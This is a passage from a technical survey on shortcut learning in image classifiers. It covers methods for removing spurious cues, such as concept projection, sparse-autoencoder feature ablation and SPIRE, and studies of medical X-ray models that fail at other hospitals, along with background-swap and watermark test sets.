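| BEiT-L, first trained on the larger ImageNet | 0.921 | 0.927 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

The robust network's large gain probably overstates how well SpuFix works. The researchers had found most of the test photographs by looking for high values of α in this network, and SpuFix subtracts exactly those values. The other networks provide a fairer test, and their gains are small. Even VOLO-D5, which improved the most of these, gained only about a fifth of what it needed for a perfect score.

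SpuFix barely lowers accuracy, and Neuhaus and colleagues consider part of the robust network's drop welcome. In classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", the cropped test photographs often don't show the object, so the network had been using the surroundings to classify them correctly.

### Projecting out a concept

Concept projection removes a direction from a network's internal activations. The developer first finds the direction v (of length 1) that stands for the cue, such as a timestamp, in the same way as TCAV. In its simplest form, the repair then removes the part of every activation a that lies along v:

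a′ = a − (a · v) v

A method called P-ClArC applies this kind of subtraction each time the model makes a prediction. It needs example images labeled for whether the cue is present, but no outlines of where the cue is.

Projecting out the spurious direction v can damage core features that overlap with it. Suppose the unit vectors for a timestamp and a sign of disease have a dot product of 0.6. Projecting out the timestamp direction leaves 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the signal along the disease direction in every image, including those without a timestamp.

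*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found this damage in practice. With the usual direction, P-ClArC slightly improved accuracy on images with the artefact but significantly lowered it on clean ones. Adjusting the direction to be closer to perpendicular to those of other concepts made the model more robust to the artefact and did less damage, but it requires the developer to identify those other concepts.

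To avoid altering clean images, *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) applies the projection only when an image meets a set condition, and it reports better results on clean images than P-ClArC. If the condition is that the image contains the cue, images with a timestamp still lose any information shared by the timestamp and the disease.

*Reveal to Revise* (2023) corrects models in a repeatable cycle. The developer looks for a spurious cue, generates annotations that mark it, corrects the model and evaluates it again, then repeats these steps if another cue appears. To find cues, the method uses the clustering of attribution maps that recovered the horse tag and a technique that shows which concepts the network has learned. The researchers ran several rounds and removed a different bias in each.

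*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) applies this line of work to medical data. In some of its tests, the researchers added timestamps to HyperKvasir, a collection of pictures from inside the digestive tract, and static noise to heart recordings. They also found a cluster of images with pacemakers, and concepts inside the network that responded to pacemakers. It is harder to decide whether to remove a pacemaker concept than a timestamp concept, because a pacemaker is real evidence of a heart condition, even if it is not the evidence a doctor wants the model to use.

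### Switching off sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders allow finer edits to a model's activations because they split the activations into thousands of features that a developer can switch off separately. They never reconstruct the activations exactly, so a prediction can change after an edit merely because information was lost. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoid this by first recording the reconstruction error. They then change the chosen feature, turn the features back into activations, add the recorded error, and run the rest of the model. Any difference in the output must therefore come from the edit.

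Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used autoencoders to repair CLIP, which in their tests classified images by comparing them with short phrases. They divided the training images into those with the cue and those without it, and selected a feature if

average activation with the cue > average activation without the cue + τ

They then set all the selected features to zero. They chose the threshold τ by trying many values on validation images. Someone must name the cue and label images for it before this procedure can start, so the autoencoder helps remove a shortcut the developer already knows about.

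The researchers tried this on three kinds of shortcut. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell men from women, with blond hair as the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the shortcut was the background, as usual. In the third task, the test photographs had misleading words written on them, such as "tiger" on a picture of something else. The table shows results for the best layer in CelebA and Waterbirds, and for the last layer in the third task.

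| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Written words, RTA-100 | Accuracy | 66% | 72% |
| Written words, PAINT | Accuracy | 63% | 67% |
| Written words, third test set | Accuracy | 54% | 79% |

The CelebA gain is less certain than it looks because the worst group is small. Its scores are all multiples of 1/180, so it apparently has 180 photographs, and the repaired model classified six more of them correctly. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy didn't change for seven of the 12 layers. When Joseph and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, the best results rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, which is still below the 50% that random guessing would give.

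The repair worked best on written words, possibly because of how the researchers selected features. For that task, they compared photographs with copies that had text added, so the two sets differed only in the text. In Waterbirds, most training pictures with water also show waterbirds, so a feature that responds to webbed feet would be more active on the pictures with water. The rule could then select it along with the features for water. Comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land would reduce this problem, but it requires group labels and enough pictures of the rare combination.

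Joseph and colleagues suggest another explanation, that backgrounds are diffuse and become entangled with other features as the image passes through the network. Their best Waterbirds result came from an early layer, which would fit this explanation. The repair for written words switched off about 1% of the 49,152 features and lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

Switching off one feature at a time may have no effect on predictions. In the single-author preprint *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on a classifier that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. He picked eight features that mostly matched parts of aircraft, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and took the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly. Blurring those patches and their immediate surroundings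 changed 22% of predictions, while blurring random regions of the same size changed 4.5%. Suppressing each feature separately across the whole image changed no predictions.

Sharma thinks the classifier's evidence is spread across many features and regions. The aircraft parts were genuine evidence for the type of aircraft, not a shortcut, but the result still matters for repair because a shortcut could be spread over several features in the same way. The comparison with blurring isn't quite even, since the blur covered up to nine of the grid's 49 cells and probably disturbed many features at once. By contrast, Stevens and colleagues report that changing features for bird markings does alter the predicted species. A developer should therefore expect to suppress a group of features and check the result each time.

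### Making new training images from a diagnosis

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) repaired models by changing their training data. Its method, SPIRE, first tests whether covering an object in a photograph changes the model's prediction. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, includes outlines of the objects in each picture, so a program can cover one object and leave the rest visible. When the researchers covered the people in photographs of people with tennis rackets, the model's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time. On unaltered photographs, the model detected 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when nobody was.

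They ran this test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which the prediction changed at least 40% of the time. The search does not require anyone to suspect a particular pair beforehand, but it can only find objects that annotators have outlined. It also found links that a check of the training data would miss. For example, people appear in 54% of photographs with toothbrushes and 54% of all photographs, so the two are almost unrelated, yet the model used people to detect toothbrushes. Some of the changed predictions may be due to the edit itself, since a grey box over a person is unlike anything in the original photographs.

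A person then decides which patterns are spurious, and SPIRE edits the training images until the spurious object no longer predicts the label. The table gives the paper's example of 200 images, in which the racket and person stand for any two objects. The last column shows an earlier method, which removes one of the two objects at random.

| Contents of image | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
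|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

SPIRE gets these numbers by making 40 copies with each of four edits. It removes the person or the racket from images with both, and adds a person or a racket to images with neither. Half of the images with a person then contain a racket, as do half of the images without a person. After random removal, the shares are 62% and 33%, so a person still predicts a racket.

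The four edits also prevent a new shortcut. If SPIRE only removed people from pictures of rackets, every grey box would appear with a racket, and a network could learn to predict rackets from the boxes. SPIRE makes equal numbers of edited images with and without a racket, so a box does not predict the label.

The table below shows average precision for four tasks. "Balanced" weights the photographs so that the spurious object no longer helps.

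| Task and shortcut | Balanced, before | Balanced, after | Original, before | Original, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO objects, 29 patterns at once | 46.2 | 47.3 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Runway or street, aeroplanes | 48.9 | 83.2 | 95.0 | 92.8 |
| Skin lesions, coloured stickers | 71.0 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| Tennis rackets, people | 79.9 | 80.5 | 93.9 | 92.9 |

The aeroplanes are the clearest success, because the model depended on them heavily and they were the only shortcut the researchers tried to remove. The gain of 1.1 points across 29 patterns is modest, though the gap in detection with and without the spurious object also shrank by 14% on average. The repair raised the model's score from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel, a separate set of photographs that show objects in unusual situations. The skin-lesion result is less certain, because the dataset had too few malignant lesions with stickers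 and the researchers had to evaluate the model on edited images.

Some versions don't need outlines. For the lesions, a simple program located the stickers, with some errors. For the rackets, Plumb and colleagues also tried a concept direction that separates images with people from images without them. They moved each image's representation across the boundary between the two groups, which in effect adds or removes a person, rather than projecting the direction out. They then trained on the results. This method needs only a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains a person. Balanced precision rose from 79.9 to 81.0, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

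In controlled trials on eight pairs of objects, SPIRE improved accuracy more than five earlier methods did, including Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty. The penalty didn't substantially shrink the difference in accuracy between images with and without the spurious object. It also didn't help with negative patterns, in which the model uses the presence of one object, such as a cat, as evidence against another, such as a tie. The penalty's success on Decoy MNIST therefore didn't carry over well to photographs. This may be because removing a person from a photograph is a much larger change than the small ones the penalty controls.

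### Checking whether a repair worked

Regenerating attribution maps is a poor way to judge a repair, because the maps can look worse even when the repair succeeds. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of each map's weight fell on the bird. In one AIM variant, worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds rose from 81.6% to 90.7%, but the share of weight on the bird fell from 68.3% to 63.0%.

The opposite mistake, missing a real spurious correlation, is more dangerous because it lets a faulty model into use. Plumb and colleagues give an example in which a saliency map of a tennis player suggests that the model doesn't rely on the person. When they removed the person, the model no longer detected the racket. When they removed the racket instead, the model still detected one. Someone relying on this map to repair the model would have found nothing to correct.

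AIM's masks are more trustworthy than such maps in one respect, because the classifier receives only the cells the mask keeps. But each cell in a deep layer summarises a wide area of the picture, so a cell over the bird can still carry information about the water around it. In a user study, participants preferred the AIM model's maps to the ordinary network's in 70.7% of cases. This shows that people find the maps convincing, but it doesn't measure what the network relies on.

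A repair can also shift a model's reliance to another cue, as *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reported. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compared networks before and after retraining without part of their data, and found that the retrained networks had lost some features and gained others to a similar extent. Some of the new features may also be shortcuts.

Ross and colleagues used this tendency in a version of their method for developers who have no masks. They train a network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, and train another with a penalty on those pixels. They repeat this several times, marking more pixels each round, and an expert chooses among the resulting networks. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already reached the accuracy for ordinary digits. By the last round, however, the networks were using the grey square again in some cases, perhaps because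 the penalty also covered much of the digits.

Plumb and colleagues judged a repair by accuracy on unedited photographs, because a model could score well on edited ones by using the grey boxes. They grouped the photographs by which of the two objects under repair appeared in them. If a group was too small, they searched the web until it had at least 30 photographs. Because the groups don't account for other objects, a model that had switched from using people to using tennis balls to detect rackets could still look repaired if most of the rackets photographed without a person had a ball beside them.

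## Medical models tested at other hospitals

Adebayo and colleagues created a shortcut by pasting hospital tags onto X-rays, but ordinary X-rays already contain traces of the hospital, the scanner and the patient's circumstances, so a model can learn shortcuts that nobody planted. The usual check is an *external test*, an OOD test on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. An *internal test* uses images of new patients from the training hospitals.

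Medical studies usually report the *AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that a model flags at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random image from a sick patient gets a higher score than one from a healthy patient. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the model ranks healthy patients above sick ones more often than not.

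### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUROCs.

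| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two networks did significantly worse at each other's hospitals than at their own. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana collection, but it has only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

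The network trained on both sources fell from 0.931 on its internal test to 0.815 in Indiana. Its internal score was misleadingly high because the test compared patients across the two sources. Within either source alone, it did about as well as the network trained on that source. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections, and NIH supplied 80% of those without pneumonia, so a rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUROC of 0.861. The size of a drop is a poor guide to which model works best at a new hospital, since the jointly trained network had the highest score of the three in Indiana despite its large drop. The small sample makes that ranking uncertain.

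Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the source without it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence, so covering the corners would not have hidden the source.

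A network that can recognise the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from each source and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
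|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, the network did as well in Indiana as internally. As the source became more predictive of pneumonia, the internal score rose and the Indiana score tended to fall. The fall is less certain than the rise because the small number of Indiana cases leaves wide margins of error. This experiment gives much stronger evidence of the cause than the original comparison, because the hospitals, scanners and labelling methods were the same in all five sets.

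Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. Another network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's system stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

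### What a drop leaves unexplained

Zech and colleagues could not say why performance fell for the networks trained on a single source, because the sources differed in several ways. Mount Sinai's patients averaged 63 years old and NIH's averaged 47. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. Mount Sinai's images were also labeled by a looser standard than those from the other two sources. A program read the radiologists' reports and counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

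Any of these differences can lower a model's AUROC even if the model does not rely on a shortcut. A model that learned the signs of severe pneumonia may be tested on milder cases, or its correct predictions may count as errors because the second hospital labelled the images differently. The differences can also raise the AUROC, for example if the second hospital's collection has only clear cases with careful labels.

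Performance can drop even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. The first set, which ran from February 2020 to February 2021, also supplied the training images. The classifier's AUROC was 0.76 on patients from that set and 0.67 on the second set, which continued until January 2022.

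### Hip fractures and the scanner

Changing the test patients while keeping the hospital system the same gives a clearer answer. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, 3% of them with a fracture, along with records of each patient and of how the hospital had handled the case. Their model predicted fracture from the image with an AUROC of 0.78. Models built the same way identified the scanner almost perfectly and predicted whether a doctor had ordered the image as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79. The hospital's records alone predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUROC of 0.89.

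The researchers then built matched test sets. They kept the 207 test images with a fracture and paired each with one without a fracture, from a patient who was as similar as possible on a list of variables. After matching on the scanner, for example, fractures are about equally common on every scanner, so a model gains nothing by recognising the scanner.

| How the researchers chose the images without fractures | AUROC |
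|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department and other hospital records | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was no better than guessing, so nearly all its apparent skill had come from the matched variables. The more usual check of matching on age and sex would have missed this. The patient and hospital variables are linked, so their contributions can't be separated exactly from the table. For example, matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates of the two busiest scanners, presumably because staff send patients with different symptoms to different machines.

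This model was unusually likely to fail in this way. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, left it unchanged, and reduced its description of each X-ray to the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. A thin fracture line was unlikely to affect them, because each image had been shrunk to 299 pixels across.

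The same study repeated the matching on an Australian hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues, whose AUROC stayed at 0.99. That model cropped each image to the hip joint before processing it at much higher resolution, and its training data contained many more fractures. The test was also easier because fewer variables were available for matching. Even so, the contrast suggests that cropping out irrelevant regions and preserving detail may help.

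Some of the information behind the 0.78 was medically valid, since a recent fall does make a fracture more likely. But a doctor who already knows about the fall may count it twice, once from the patient and once through the model's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

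### COVID-19 radiographs from separate archives

Early in the pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 images from one archive and their negative images from another, so any difference between the archives predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this near worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, journal version 2021). They rebuilt such classifiers on two collections. The first joined 408 positive images, taken mostly from figures in scientific papers, to 112,120 negative images from NIH. The second was meant to be fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images that all came from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different archives and periods.

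DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each collection and tested them on the other. The AUROCs fell from 0.995 and 0.992 on internal tests to 0.70 and 0.76 on external tests. Measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, the networks lost roughly half of their performance. Although the Valencia images came from a single region, using them did little to prevent the drop.

The researchers then checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same gap, so the size of the model wasn't the cause. The positive images from scientific papers probably showed clearer signs of disease than the Valencia images, which were labelled from laboratory tests. So the researchers relabelled the Valencia images, and counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained. This made a shortcut the most likely explanation, but the external test could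 not show which feature was involved.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for candidate spurious features using attribution maps from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues considered the method provably reliable at marking important pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues' later theorem about complete and linear methods gives reason to doubt this, so the study's editing experiments are important.

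In one experiment, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative image. It fell only slightly for the positive image, to just under 99%, but this change was still far larger than those from swapping random patches. In another test, the researchers moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders usually appeared in the positive archive. The estimate rose from about one in 76,000 to just under 1%. The markers and the patient's position therefore strongly affected the networks, but neither explains every prediction.

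The researchers used generated images to show differences that a map might miss. They trained a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. It learned to make negative X-rays resemble those in the positive archive, and vice versa. Training also required that converting an image and then converting it back should restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The generated images differed from the originals in the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also in the markers and border brightness.

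A generator of this kind learns how two archives differ, but a classifier might not rely on those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the altered images to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class, so the combined changes were enough to reverse a diagnosis. The test doesn't show how much the markers and the lungs each contributed, because the generator changed them at the same time.

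Better data collection may prevent some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect particular differences between positive and negative images. These networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Other shortcuts could remain in those three. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital contribute both positive and negative images. Zech and colleagues' experiment suggests that the proportion of positive images should also be the same at every hospital, because even a hospital that supplies both kinds can have a much higher rate of disease than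 the others.

### Shortcuts that carry over to the next hospital

An external test reveals a network's reliance on a cue only if the cue's link with the disease changes between hospitals. It can therefore miss reliance on chest drains if hospitals everywhere use them. Zech and colleagues raise the same concern about portable scanners, which hospitals tend to use for sicker patients.

DeGrave and colleagues found signs of this in their own external scores. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam also worked well on the other collection, and the difference in positioning between positive and negative patients appeared in both. Some of the remaining AUROC of 0.70 or 0.76 could therefore come from shortcuts. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the diagnostic networks' performance. That is plausible, but they showed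 only that these cues could carry over and did not measure how much of the external score depended on them.

### Varying what a model encodes

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that doesn't need data from a second hospital. The test is for attributes such as age, which are harder to judge than a marker because they can be real evidence of disease. A model's use of age counts as a shortcut if it makes the model's errors less equal between older and younger patients without considerably improving its overall performance.

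The method trains a family of networks that encode age to different degrees. Each network has a shared body and two output branches, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts the patient's age. During training, corrections from both branches update the body, and the researchers multiply those from the age branch by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the body encode more information about age, a negative one makes it remove that information, and zero gives the ordinary model. The researchers used 25 factors with five training runs each, making 125 networks.

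They then froze the body of each network and trained a simple predictor to recover age from it. A low error means the network encodes age strongly. They also measured how steeply the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with the patient's age. If the networks that encode age more strongly also have more unequal errors, they count it as a shortcut. The statistic is the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the inequality in detection errors, so a shortcut gives a negative value.

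Brown and colleagues first tried this on fluid around the lungs (effusion) in NIH X-rays, where patients with the condition were about three years older on average. The correlation was −0.22, which was statistically significant. It strengthened to −0.67 when they selectively removed patients to widen the age gap to 11 years, and was no longer significant when they matched the ages. The test thus responded correctly to a link between age and effusion of known strength. In the widened set, networks trained to remove age had about half the inequality and only slightly lower overall performance. Matching the ages gave fairer networks without lowering AUROC.

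The experiment also shows that testing whether a network encodes an attribute doesn't measure how much the network depends on it. Among networks that predicted age about equally well, with an average error of around nine years, those trained on matched data had error rates that varied by 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on the widened set.

In the data for a skin-disease model, patients with acne were on average almost 19 years younger than the others. The model encoded age and its errors were unequal across ages, but the test showed no significant link between how strongly a network encoded age and how unequal its errors were. Brown and colleagues conclude that something else probably caused the inequality, such as acne looking different in older patients. That conclusion is uncertain because the correlation for acne was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as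 a shortcut for effusion. The test also showed that an enlarged-heart classifier used race as a shortcut, and some alternative networks were fairer without being less accurate.

Shortcut testing can detect a cue that every hospital shares, provided someone has recorded it for each patient. It shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much harm the shortcut does. It also requires training a family of networks, and it can mislead if changing the factor doesn't reliably change the encoding, or if some groups of patients are too small for their error rates to be measured accurately.

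### Recalibrating a model that relies on chest drains

If a shortcut has been recorded in the data, correcting the model's final scores may be enough to mitigate it. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) studied chest drains, which can cause a model that relies on them to miss untreated collapsed lungs. They used two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and SIIM-ACR. In the training images they selected from each, three quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with one quarter of those without a collapsed lung.

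The models were scored by AUROC on two kinds of test. In the *aligned* test, only the patients with a collapsed lung have drains, so the shortcut helps. In the *misaligned* test, only the healthy patients have drains. On CheXpert, a DenseNet (a common type of image network) had an AUROC of 0.995 on the aligned test after standard training, but only 0.23 on the misaligned one. It usually rated a healthy patient with a drain as more likely to have a collapsed lung than an untreated patient who had one.

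Kina and Petersen explain this through *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a score of 0.8, 80% have the disease. Standard training tends to calibrate each group to its own rate of disease (its prevalence), so patients with drains start from a higher score. The remedy is to convert both groups' scores to the same prevalence. If a group has prevalence π and a patient has score r, the score at a common prevalence of 50% would be

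new score = (r / π) / (r / π + (1 − r) / (1 − π))

In an invented example, the disease is present in 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without. A healthy patient with a drain scores 0.6, and an untreated patient with a collapsed lung scores 0.4. The formula changes these scores to 0.33 and 0.67, which ranks the sick patient higher. In practice, the researchers left the network unchanged and fitted a separate correction curve for each group on validation images, weighted so that sick and healthy patients counted equally.

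| Model and data | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

According to the paper's discussion, the correction raised both of the first model's scores to 0.73, but the aligned score in fact fell steeply to that level. Some loss is unavoidable when a model stops using a cue that helps on the aligned test. Each test set had only 100 images, apparently 25 from each combination of disease and drain, so chance could easily shift these AUROCs by 0.1.

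The method requires a label showing whether each patient has a drain, both for the validation set and for new patients. For CheXpert, most of these labels came from another classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test of 60 images. The researchers kept only the images it was most confident about. A hospital could record drains directly, but the method can't correct for a cue that nobody has noticed.

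The result also helps locate the shortcut within the network. If the DenseNet had responded only to drains, its aligned and misaligned AUROCs would have added up to 1 however the scores of patients with and without drains were adjusted, because any adjustment that raised one AUROC would have lowered the other equally. On CheXpert, they added up to about 1.22 before the correction and 1.46 after it, so the network had retained real information about the disease. Kina and Petersen conclude that the fault lay mainly in the *classification head*, the last layers, which turn the network's internal representation into a diagnosis.

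The results for MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight support this view more directly. Other developers had trained these large networks on medical images, and Kina and Petersen kept them frozen and trained only a two-layer head. The head must therefore have learned to rely on drains, even if the frozen network made drains easy to recognise. The correction also seems to have gone too far for these two models, since they now did better on the misaligned test than on the aligned one.

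The evidence on the DenseNet is weaker because the researchers had trained all its layers on the biased data. Recalibrating the final scores can't show which layer made them depend on the drains. The earlier layers may also have learned fewer signs of a collapsed lung than they would have without the drains to rely on, and recalibration can't add information that the network never learned.

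## Shifted test sets for everyday photographs

Researchers can change one feature of an everyday photograph and leave the rest alone, so a drop in accuracy has fewer possible causes than a drop at a second hospital. The edit itself can still lower accuracy, for example by covering part of the object or leaving unnatural edges around it. A good test therefore needs a control, such as images with the same kind of edit in which the suspected shortcut still matches the label.

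### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built such a control into ImageNet-9, which they introduced in *Noise or Signal*. They merged several hundred ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and fish. They then cut the objects out of the test photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one version, Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class. In the other, Mixed-Rand, it comes from a photograph of a randomly chosen class. The measure of reliance on the background is

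background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Both versions contain pasted objects, so any harm from cutting and pasting should lower both scores about equally and cancel out. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would count that harm as reliance on the background. The gap slightly underestimates this reliance, because a randomly chosen class is sometimes the right one.

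Networks could often name an object's class from the background after the object was removed. When the researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of the objects they otherwise recognised. This is a worst-case figure, since an object counts as a failure if any of the backgrounds tried causes a mistake, and it is a poor guide to how often a network fails on ordinary pictures. More accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

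ImageNet-9 misses some shortcuts because its nine classes are broad. A network that tells two breeds of dog apart by the sofa or the snow behind them loses no accuracy, because either answer counts as "dog". The test also can't detect reliance on a cue on the object, such as a collar, because the cue moves to the new background along with the dog.

### The carton watermark

ImageNet-W, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tests for a single cue found in ImageNet's training photographs. Many training pictures in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one, and a standard ResNet-50 labels only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes. The ordinary test results therefore contained a hint of the problem, but only in the accuracy for that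 one class out of a thousand.

The researchers overlaid a transparent watermark on every validation image. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", because they had found that networks respond to a watermark whatever its text. A network that relies on the watermark should predict "carton" more often, which raises its accuracy on cartons and lowers it on other classes. The table gives both changes in percentage points, along with the rise in the probability that the network assigns to "carton" for images of cartons.

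| Network | Main training images | Ordinary accuracy | Overall accuracy lost | Carton accuracy gained | Rise in carton probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 | 42.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | 6.2 | 34 | 32.6 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9% | 3.5 | 30 | 29.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web collection | 76.5% | 4.4 | 12 | 1.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | 4.9 | 12 | 13.8 |
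| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9% | 3.6 | 16 | 12.0 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14 | 3.6 billion Instagram images | 88.5% | 3.1 | 18 | 20.3 |

The loss in overall accuracy is a poor measure of this shortcut, because a watermark across the middle of a picture also hides part of the object, and ImageNet-W has no control like Mixed-Same to separate the two effects. Averaged over all the test images, the ResNet-50's probability for "carton" rose by 7.6 points while its accuracy fell by 26.7 points, so much of the loss probably has other causes. For the CLIP network trained on OpenAI's collection, the average carton probability rose by only 0.01 points, but accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

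The gain on real cartons is more specific, since hiding part of a carton should make it harder to recognise. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a gain of 12 points comes from six pictures.

### Web-scale training and the watermark

CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, so it can help test whether very large and varied collections remove shortcuts. In the table's overall losses, most of the improvement over the ResNet-50 also appears without web training. The two transformers trained on ImageNet alone lost 6.2 and 3.5 points, close to the losses of the CLIP networks and far below the ResNet-50's 26.7. The type of network and the training method evidently matter a great deal here.

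The carton columns separate the training collections better. All but one of the ImageNet-only networks that the researchers tested gained 30 points or more on cartons, and the exception gained 22. The CLIP networks gained between 12 and 16. Web training appears to have weakened the link between watermarks and cartons without removing it. The link probably remains because many carton pictures on the web have the same kind of watermark, which the researchers found when they looked through LAION, a public collection of captioned web images that developers use to train versions of CLIP. The shortcut seems to come from carton factories watermarking their product photographs online, so collecting more web pictures also collects more examples of it.

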